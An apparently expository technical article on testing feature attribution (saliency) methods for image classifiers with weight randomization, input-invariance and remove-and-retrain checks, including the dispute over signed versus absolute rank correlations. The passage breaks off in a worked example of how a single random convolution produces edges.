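# Randomization, input-invariance and remove-and-retrain tests for feature attribution methods

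## What attribution methods compute and why their maps need testing

Feature attribution methods give each part of an input a score for its role in a model's prediction. Researchers developed most of the methods below for neural networks that classify images. Such a network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel and color channel, and transforms the list in a series of layers. The last layer produces a score for every class the network can recognize, such as gazelle, fireboat or tiger cat, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The transformation depends on weights, often millions of them, learned from labeled examples. A person can't tell from reading the weights why the network classified a particular photograph as a gazelle. An attribution method partly explains the prediction by giving each pixel a score, and people usually view these scores as a heatmap.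 Researchers use "attribution map" and "saliency map" interchangeably for the result.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that attribution could show a doctor which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis and help developers debug a network. Both uses depend on the map's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model used. But Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that explanations computed after training may not reflect the true basis of a prediction.

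### From slopes to contributions

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be the input and $S(x)$ the score of the class of interest. Researchers normally use the raw score, before the final softmax converts all class scores into probabilities, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

The simplest map comes from an analogy with linear models. In a linear model, $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, observed that a linear function approximates it in the neighborhood of any given image. The weights of that approximation are the gradient of the score:

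$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. To get a single number per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for color images, kept the largest value across the three channels. The whole computation needs one backward pass through the network.

A gradient describes the model's behavior only very close to the input, so it can be zero for a feature that has already had its full effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$ is the function that many networks apply to each unit's weighted sum. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the model's only feature gets no credit for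 raising the output from 0 to 1.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature ($\odot$ means entry by entry):

$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input is meant to turn a measure of sensitivity into a measure of contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe two side effects of the multiplication. If 0 encodes black, a black ball on a white background can never show up on the map, however much the network relied on it. A sharp edge in the photograph can also create one in the product, even where the gradient has none.

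Integrated Gradients is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for flat regions. It requires a reference input $x'$ that stands for "no information", which the literature often calls a baseline; for images they suggest a black one. The method moves in a straight line from the reference input to the actual input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

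In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. In the one-variable example with reference 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

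### A linear model by hand

The function $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ has output 1 at $x = (1, 1)$ and gradient $(2, -1)$ at every input. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by $(1, 1)$, which also gives $(2, -1)$. For Integrated Gradients with a zero reference input $x'$, the gradient equals $w = (2, -1)$ at every point of the path, so the integral is $w$. The scores are $(x - x') \odot w = (2, -1)$, which sum to $f(x) - f(0) = 1$, as completeness requires. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) has an extra factor of 1/2 in its version of this derivation, which is a mistake because the halved scores would sum to 1/2.

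The three methods agree only because both features equal 1. At $x = (1, 4)$ the gradient is still $(2, -1)$, while the other two methods give $(2, -4)$. By size, the gradient now ranks $x_1$ first and the other two rank $x_2$ first. Neither ranking is wrong, because "importance" has more than one meaning even in a model this simple. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature, and the other two measure how much the feature adds to the output compared with a value of zero.

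### Changing the rules of the backward pass

To compute a gradient, software starts at the class score and works back to the pixels, layer by layer. When the backward signal reaches a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation lets it through if the unit was active (had a positive value) for this image and blocks it otherwise. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition. Their Guided Backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative. With $a$ for the unit's activation and $R$ for the arriving signal, the rule is

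$$R_{\text{passed on}} = \mathbf{1}[a > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The aim was a cleaner picture of the image parts that excite a neuron high up in the network, and the pictures are indeed strikingly crisp. The price is that the result is no longer the gradient of anything, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, had a different complaint about Guided Backpropagation: in a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for "cat" looks nearly the same as its map for "dog". Their method works on the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid, which gives the grid a weight. It then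 adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network, of the regions that speak for the chosen class. Guided Grad-CAM stretches this map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map:

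$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the class-specific location from one factor and the fine detail (a cat's stripes, say) from the other.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, dispenses with gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as a stock of "relevance" to distribute backward over the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. Unit $i$, with activation $x_i$, sends $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, whose total input is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. Its relevance is then

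$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

A unit that supplied 30 percent of the input to unit $j$ thus receives 30 percent of $j$'s relevance. The total stays constant from layer to layer, apart from what the bias terms $b_j$ absorb. When $z_j$ is close to zero, the fraction becomes very large, so Bach and colleagues offer a variant that adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, and another that handles positive and negative contributions separately. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and results for one rule may not hold for the others. In the linear example, LRP gives $x_i w_i$, the same $(2, -1)$ as gradient times input. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that the $\varepsilon$ variant equals gradient times input in any ReLU network without bias terms.

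### Averaging over noise

Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues traced how the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed as they altered an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The derivatives swung widely, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. They concluded that a local average should be more meaningful than the value at one point. SmoothGrad makes $N$ copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise $g_i$ to each, computes a map $E$ for every copy and averages:

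$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{E(x + g_1) + E(x + g_2) + \dots + E(x + g_N)}{N}$$

The underlying map $E$ can come from the gradient or almost any other method. Smilkov and colleagues found that using more than about 50 noisy copies hardly changed the maps, and they preferred noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel value range.

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging. No paper had introduced it when Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested it; they had found it as the default setting in SmoothGrad's public code. VarGrad, which *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) describes as the variance counterpart of SmoothGrad, takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean:

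$$E_{\text{SG-SQ}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i)^2, \qquad E_{\text{VG}}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[E(x + g_i)\big]$$

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both combine many noisy estimates into one ranking of pixels and discard the sign of the scores. The mean of a set of squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so $E_{\text{SG-SQ}} = E_{\text{VG}} + (E_{\text{SG}})^2$. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) instead uses the name "SmoothGrad Squared" for the last term alone, the square of the averaged map.

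On the linear example, with the gradient as the underlying map, SmoothGrad returns $(2, -1)$ and SmoothGrad-Squared returns $(4, 1)$. VarGrad returns $(0, 0)$ because a constant gradient has no variance. A high VarGrad score marks a pixel whose influence is unstable near the input, which is not what importance usually means.

### The missing answer key

Ten attribution methods applied to one photograph can produce very different maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical orderings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). They trace much of the disagreement to the methods' built-in assumptions, such as the choice of reference input, and consider it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct until someone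 specifies what the scores should measure.

Attribution scores are hard to check. One can grade a classifier by comparing its predictions with the true labels in the dataset, but no ordinary dataset contains the true importance of each pixel to a particular network. Hooker and colleagues remark that anyone who had that information would not need to estimate it. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) similarly notes that knowing the true importance would require full insight into how the model reaches its decisions, which is what the maps are meant to provide.

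Researchers have therefore used substitutes, such as checking whether the map falls on the object that the label names. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the bright regions of their maps and compared them with the boxes in the ImageNet photo collection. Grad-CAM's box was wrong for 56.5 percent of images, against 61.1 percent for the plain gradient. This test measures how well a map finds objects, and it measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the object alone. Networks often use the surroundings too. Bach and colleagues noticed that blue sky seemed to count in favor of "airplane" in one of their classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues found a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. If a model relies on sky or leaves, a faithful map will highlight them and score worse on this test. When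 a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the method or with the model, and Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical evaluation that separated the two.

Artificial tasks avoid part of the problem. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known in advance. But the masks of these objects mark what a network should use to solve the task, and a trained network may solve it another way.

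### Why a convincing picture proves little

Much early work judged maps by eye because there was no ground truth to compare them with. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged doing this with a random sample of 200 images. They checked whether the highlights fell on the object and whether, in a picture of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" favored the monkey. They also conceded that the speckle SmoothGrad removes might accurately show scattered pixels that matter to the network, in which case the smoothed map would be less faithful than the original.

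Adebayo and colleagues showed the weakness of visual judgment by comparing attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses only the image, with no training data or network. For three photographs, its output looked strikingly similar to several methods' attribution maps for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, and most of all to those from Guided Backpropagation. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted under the label "junco" readily takes it as the reason for the label. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias. The edge detector's output invites the same interpretation, although it contains no information about why the network chose the label.

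A faithful map may also look like an edge drawing, because outlines carry much of what distinguishes one object from another and a network may well rely on them. The resemblance alone therefore does not show that a method is unfaithful. But a map that depends on the model can look like a drawing that ignores it, so a map's appearance is not evidence of its faithfulness. Telling them apart requires changing something and checking whether the map changes with it.

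### Rejecting a method by its invariances

Every attribution method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. The edge detector is an extreme case, since its output does not depend on the network at all. Adebayo and colleagues consider a method unfit for a task if it has an invariance that conflicts with that task. For example, a developer looking for a fault in the weights needs maps that change when the weights change. Maps that are the same for a working network and a scrambled one cannot help find the fault, however sensible they look. A method that is unfit for this task may still be useful for another, as an edge detector is for finding outlines.

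Attribution maps should stay the same under some changes to a network. Sundararajan and colleagues require two networks that give equal outputs for every input to receive equal attributions, even if their internal implementations differ, and show that LRP violates this requirement. If the maps differ between two such networks, they depend on something other than the networks' outputs.

The rule can be used to reject a method but not to confirm that it works. For example, a program could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator and output the resulting noise as a map. The map would change whenever the weights changed, even though it explained nothing about the network.

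Four tests apply these ideas. The weight randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues compares a trained model's maps before and after replacing some or all of its weights with random values. Their label randomization test compares the maps of a model trained on true labels with those of a model trained on shuffled labels. The input invariance test of Kindermans and colleagues adds a constant to every input, adjusts the model so that its computation stays the same, and checks whether the map also stays the same. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR ("remove and retrain") test deletes the top-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy.

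ROAR does not test the map for invariance, so it needs a different basis for comparison. Hooker and colleagues compare the accuracy lost under a method's pixel ranking with the accuracy lost under two control rankings that do not depend on the model. One control assigns scores at random, and the other uses an edge detector.

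## Randomizing the model's weights

The weight randomization test requires neither retraining nor knowledge of the correct scores. Adebayo and colleagues carry it out as follows:

1. Take a trained network and an image, and compute the attribution map for one class.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values, leaving the other layers as they are.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and class, and measure its similarity to the original map.
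4. Randomize the next layer down as well, compare again, and continue until no trained weights remain.

They call this cascading randomization. Let $\theta$ stand for the trained weights and $\theta^{(k)}$ for the weights after randomization of the top $k$ layers. Each image then yields a series of similarities, one for each step:

$$s_k = \mathrm{sim}\big(E(x;\theta),\; E(x;\theta^{(k)})\big), \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots, L$$

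If a method depends on the weights, $s_k$ should fall as $k$ grows. The fall should start early, since a random output layer alone makes the class scores arbitrary. If $s_k$ falls only near the end, the map depends mainly on the lowest layers, which in image networks respond to simple patterns such as edges.

Cascading randomization is cumulative, so a change in the map at the tenth step may be partly due to the previous nine. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also used independent randomization, in which they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else. This shows how much a map depends on each layer separately.

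They mainly tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. They divided it into 17 blocks and randomized all of a block's learned parameters at once, including biases and normalization variables. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST. Before randomization, the convolutional network was 99.2 percent accurate on MNIST and the fully connected network was 98.7 percent accurate. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

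### How to measure the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures, which can disagree sharply about the same pair of maps.

Spearman rank correlation replaces every score with its rank, then computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. The result runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop paper from the same group, justifies the choice by arguing that people use a map mainly to see which parts of the input rank highest.

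The first two measures are rank correlations. One uses the scores as they are, and the other takes absolute values first, so strong evidence against a class ranks as high as strong evidence for it. Suppose three pixels have scores $(3, -2, 1)$ in one map and $(-3, 2, -1)$ in the other. The correlation is 1 with absolute values and −1 with signs. If randomization randomly flips the signs of the scores but keeps their sizes, the absolute version stays at 1 while the signed version falls to about 0.

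Rank correlation ignores where the pixels are. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the two maps window by window, here with windows five pixels wide. For windows $a$ and $b$, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The value is high when the windows have similar brightness and contrast and their light and dark spots coincide. The average over all windows is the score for the pair of maps.

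The fourth measure compares outlines by correlating the two maps' histograms of gradients. A histogram of gradients divides an image into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, and records the direction and strength of the edges in each cell. "Gradient" in this name means the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the gradient of the network. Two maps that outline the same bird score high even if their individual pixels differ.

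Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with random noise for 50 ImageNet photographs to find out what counts as a low value. For the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all four measures averaged less than 0.005 in absolute value. So a similarity of 0.3 between a trained network's map and a randomized network's map is far more than noise would produce, although noise is an easy baseline to exceed for some methods.

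### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Their maps changed as the randomization moved down through Inception v3.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the practical danger with an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. A radiologist who saw only the second map could not tell that the network had learned nothing.

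In the first version of their 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues called Guided Backpropagation completely invariant to the model's weights. They withdrew this claim in an erratum published with their code. The method's map doesn't depend on the weights of the higher layers, but it becomes distorted once the randomization reaches the lower ones. Even when every layer is randomized, the map looks a good deal like the input image. Adebayo and colleagues consider the paper's findings otherwise unchanged, which seems fair, since the higher layers hold much of what a network has learned about telling classes apart.

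Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still recognizable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation of absolute values also showed a resemblance to the original maps. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, meaning that a pixel that had counted in favor of "junco" was now about as likely to count against it. Randomizing one layer at a time divided the methods in much the same way.

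*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that, as in Inception, the outline of a bird remains in the LRP map of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, after several blocks are randomized. A modified version of LRP removed much of the outline. On the related network VGG-19, the paper also found that gradient times input was much less sensitive to randomization than a modified version of that method.

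### The dispute over signs

The mixed verdict on Integrated Gradients came out of a dispute. The workshop paper had claimed more broadly that networks with random weights produce maps "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks. Its only numerical measure was rank correlation, averaged over 200 images per dataset. The claim included even the plain gradient, whose correlation on Inception v3 fell at first but then held steady through the middle blocks.

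Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent Integrated Gradients, defended the method in *A Note about*. They attributed the high correlations to the workshop paper's use of absolute values and its inclusion of pixels whose score is zero for any network.

Because Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, a black reference input gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the weights. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black. When the scores are absolute values, these pixels all tie for last place in both maps, so the two rankings match for most of the image.

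A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let a share $p$ of the pixels score zero in both maps, and let the remaining scores be positive and unrelated. The only thing that the two orderings have in common is then the gap between the zero pixels and the rest. For a large image, this gap alone produces a rank correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{1 + p + p^2}$$

When half the pixels are zero, $\rho$ is 0.86, consistent with the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly found in their simulation. When 80 percent are zero, $\rho$ is 0.98. Two unrelated networks would thus produce about the same correlation as the workshop paper's value of nearly 1.0 for Integrated Gradients on MNIST.

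Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading test on 50 MNIST images and compared three ways of computing the correlation:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | Falls to 0.0 |

Multiplication by the image can explain the 0.4 in the middle row. Once the output layer is random, the gradient is effectively random too, but the method still multiplies it by the image. Sundararajan and Taly simulated this by multiplying each image by two separate random vectors and comparing the products, which had an average correlation of 0.424. The maps of the trained and the randomized network were therefore about as similar as the maps of two random networks given the same digit.

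They made a similar case about the pictures. When they drew positive and negative scores in separate colors, parts of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative as the randomization proceeded. The trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes, while the randomized networks' maps looked disjointed. They also pointed out that the usual display stretches every map to the full range of brightness, which hides how large the scores are. The sum of the scores, which by completeness tracks the class score, approached zero as the weights became random. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the random weights were very small, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and their size probably explains part of it, rather than the loss of what the network had learned.

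The statistical objection is correct, and it explains the near-perfect correlations on MNIST. It explains much less about Integrated Gradients on photographs. Few photographs are 80 percent black, so shared zeros can't explain why the junco remains visible after Inception v3's weights are randomized. Sundararajan and Taly did not try to explain this in their reply, which covered one method on one dataset. They said explicitly that they had not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy, and they agreed that displays needed more work because people look at the pictures and not at the numbers.

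In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) provide the missing evidence on photographs. They ran the cascading test on an Inception model using Integrated Gradients with the usual multiplication by $x - x'$ and without it. The rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was random. But from the third step on, the maps without the multiplication looked random, while those with it still showed the structure of the photograph, and their SSIM was almost twice as high. Much of what survives in the usual version is therefore the input image itself, as the reply's 0.424 had already suggested for digits.

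The result also depends on the kind of data, so findings about Integrated Gradients on photographs do not carry over to text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. After randomization, the maps from both versions no longer resembled the originals, with a median similarity near zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of those numbers' scores. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so the multiplication has no visible effect.

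Both sides were partly right, because the signs of Integrated Gradients scores depend strongly on the weights, while their sizes depend partly on the image alone. Displaying absolute values discards the signs, which are the part of the map that depends most on the model. Adebayo and colleagues partly accepted this in their 2018 paper, where they reported rank correlations with and without absolute values and included displays that keep the signs. But their calibration against random noise does not fully answer the objection. For a method that multiplies by the input, a fairer reference point is the similarity between the maps of two random networks, which is 0.42 rather than 0 on the visible part of an MNIST digit.

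### A weather model

The test has since become a routine check on new software. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit that draws attribution maps for weather models on a globe. They used the test to verify that the toolkit worked for Aurora, Microsoft's forecasting model. Because Aurora predicts fields such as temperature and humidity and has no class score to explain, they chose a single forecast number, such as the average humidity over a box in the Alps, and mapped which parts of the current atmosphere it depended on.

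They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients with a blurred copy of the weather data as the reference input, and two methods that hide parts of the input and record how the forecast changes. RISE hides random regions, and ViT-CX hides regions that the network represents in similar ways. They randomized Aurora's weights in a cascade from the output stage back to the input stage. The maps became less similar to the originals as more of the model became random, and by the end every map was nearly constant.

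Koprolin and colleagues also randomized the whole model at once, using five sets of random weights for each of three forecasts. Integrated Gradients, RISE and ViT-CX collapsed in all 15 runs, and the gradient collapsed in 10. The "spatial energy" of the maps, which reflects how strongly they vary across the globe, fell on average to less than a thousandth of its original value for every method.

This is a clear pass, but of a different kind from the gradient's pass on Inception v3. A nearly constant map has hardly any pattern left to compare, and the published results give no correlation values for the three methods that always collapsed. The most likely explanation is that the randomized Aurora barely responded to its input, in which case all four methods should return almost nothing. That is the correct output for such a model, and it rules out the toolkit drawing its patterns from the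 weather data alone. It is less informative about whether a faint outline of the input would reappear if the collapsed maps were rescaled to full brightness. Koprolin and colleagues describe the checks as preliminary, and as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the maps.

### Larger and smaller image networks

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied a variant of the test to networks of different sizes. They used convolutional networks (ResNets and DenseNets) and vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The networks classified photographs as cats or dogs.

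Their procedure was neither cascading nor independent. They randomized ten layers chosen at random and computed the "degradation" of each map, defined as

$$1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the maps before and after. A value near 1 means that nothing of the original map is left. Each figure below is an average over three training runs, with 32 images per run. GradientSHAP is a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over several reference inputs and adds noise. Feature Permutation swaps patches of the image with those of other images and records how much the model's performance suffers.

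| Model | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Grad-CAM | Feature Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
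| ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

All the maps changed considerably. Among the convolutional networks, the maps for the larger network in each pair usually changed more, except with Grad-CAM on the ResNets. Among the transformers, the maps for the smaller network usually changed more, so size had no consistent effect. The comparison is also uneven, because ten layers are a much larger share of ResNet-18 than of ResNet-101. If anything, this makes the ResNet result more striking, since the maps for ResNet-101 changed more even though a smaller share of its layers was randomized.

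Grad-CAM has the lowest degradation in every row, although it passed the 2018 test. The coarseness of its maps may partly explain this. In a ResNet that receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, the Grad-CAM map has only 7 by 7 cells before enlargement. Two unrelated maps with 49 independent cells would have an average $|r|$ of about 0.11 by chance, and more if neighboring cells resemble each other. A completely replaced map would then score about 0.9 at most, which is what the pretrained ResNet-50 reached. However, chance correlations this small can't explain scores below 0.6, so some of the original Grad-CAM pattern probably survived in the other networks. Cedro and Chlebus don't report a comparison with random maps, which would show how much survived. Their measure also ignores the sign of $r$, so it treats a map with all its signs reversed as unchanged.

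The largest difference in the table is between two versions of ResNet-50, one trained only on the pet photographs and the other trained on ImageNet first. They classified the pets almost equally well, but randomization removed nearly everything from the pretrained network's maps and left recognizable remnants in the other's. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining makes the maps depend more on the learned weights. The pretrained transformers fit this conclusion less well, since their Integrated Gradients maps scored only 0.80.

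Maps that depended more on the model's weights did not match human-marked regions better. Cedro and Chlebus compared pretrained and newly trained networks on pet photographs and chest X-rays, checking their maps against regions that people had marked. In 60 comparisons, the pretrained network did better in 15, the newly trained one did as well or better in 15, and the other 30 showed no significant difference.

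## Why some maps survive random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if a bird is still visible in its attribution map, its shape must come from the photograph. Some methods multiply their scores by the pixel values, which brings the shape into the map. A convolution can also mark edges even if its weights are random. Other methods alter the backward pass so that it partly reconstructs the image, or so that the upper layers no longer affect the map.

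### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input gives pixel $i$ the score $x_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at that pixel. If $x_i = 0$, the score is zero for every possible network. Take an image of five pixels, $x = (0, 0, 0, 4, 8)$, and two networks with quite different gradients:

| | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, −2, 1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 4, −8) |
| Network B | (−1, 1, 2, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, −4, 8) |

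Without their signs, both products equal the image, (0, 0, 0, 4, 8), so their absolute rank correlation is 1. With the signs, the three zeros tie in the middle of both rankings and the other two pixels swap places, so the correlation is −1. The gradients alone have an absolute rank correlation of −0.25, so the perfect agreement comes entirely from multiplying them by the image.

The example is tidy because the two gradients have the same size at the last two pixels. In real maps the sizes differ, but the brightness of the image still contributes. Logarithms separate the two influences:

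$$\log|x_i g_i| = \log|x_i| + \log|g_i|$$

The first term is the same for both networks. Suppose their gradients are unrelated to each other and to the image, and vary equally in size. Over the pixels that are not zero, the correlation between the two maps' log sizes is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|) + \mathrm{Var}(\log|g|)}$$

For normally distributed gradients and pixel values spread evenly between black and white, this is about 0.45. It is higher for images with more contrast and does not depend on black pixels. A junco can therefore remain visible even in a photograph with almost no black, where shared zeros cannot explain it.

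If no pixel value is negative, the score $x_i g_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$, so its sign depends only on the network. Randomizing the output layer therefore makes the signs arbitrary, but the image still influences the sizes of the scores. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ has the same effect in Integrated Gradients with a black reference input, which explains that method's mixed results in 2018.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a simulation like Sundararajan and Taly's, multiplying images by random vectors in place of gradients. They also found that the structure of the image dominated the products, especially for sparse images such as MNIST digits. They point out that other methods, including DeepLIFT, approximate the product of input and gradient. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, like Integrated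 Gradients, respond to randomization once the multiplication is left out. They recommend that users compare maps made with and without the multiplier. That comparison won't help with Guided Backpropagation, which has no multiplier.

### Edges from a single convolution

Adebayo and colleagues also analyzed a network small enough to work out by hand. It applies one 3-by-3 filter $w$ to a grayscale image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds up their outputs:

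$$S(x) = \sum_{p,q} \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{pq}), \qquad u_{pq} = \sum_{|k|,\,|l|\,\leq\,1} w_{kl}\, x_{p-k,\,q-l}$$

Let $a_{pq}$ be 1 if $u_{pq} \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise, which is the slope of the ReLU. Pixel $(i,j)$ affects only the nine units around it, and it enters unit $(i+k, j+l)$ with weight $w_{kl}$. Away from the border of the image, the chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{|k|,\,|l|\,\leq\,1} w_{kl}\, a_{i+k,\,j+l}$$

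The gradient at a pixel thus depends on the image only through nine on-off switches. In a region of uniform brightness $c > 0$, every unit receives $c \sum w_{kl}$, so the switches are all on or all off. The gradient is then the same at every pixel well inside the region, either $\sum w_{kl}$ or 0, regardless of the value of $c$, so a pale sky and a dark wall look the same on this map. Near an edge, some switches can be on and others off, and the gradient is then the sum of only the weights whose switches are on.

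A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Let the filter be $(w_{-1}, w_0, w_1) = (-2, 2, 1)$, and let the brightness step up from 1 to 5:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Switch | on | on | on | off | on | on | on | on |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row continues at both ends. The last dark pixel's unit receives $-2 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = -7$, so it switches off. This changes the gradient at three pixels, all at the step, and leaves it at 1 everywhere else.

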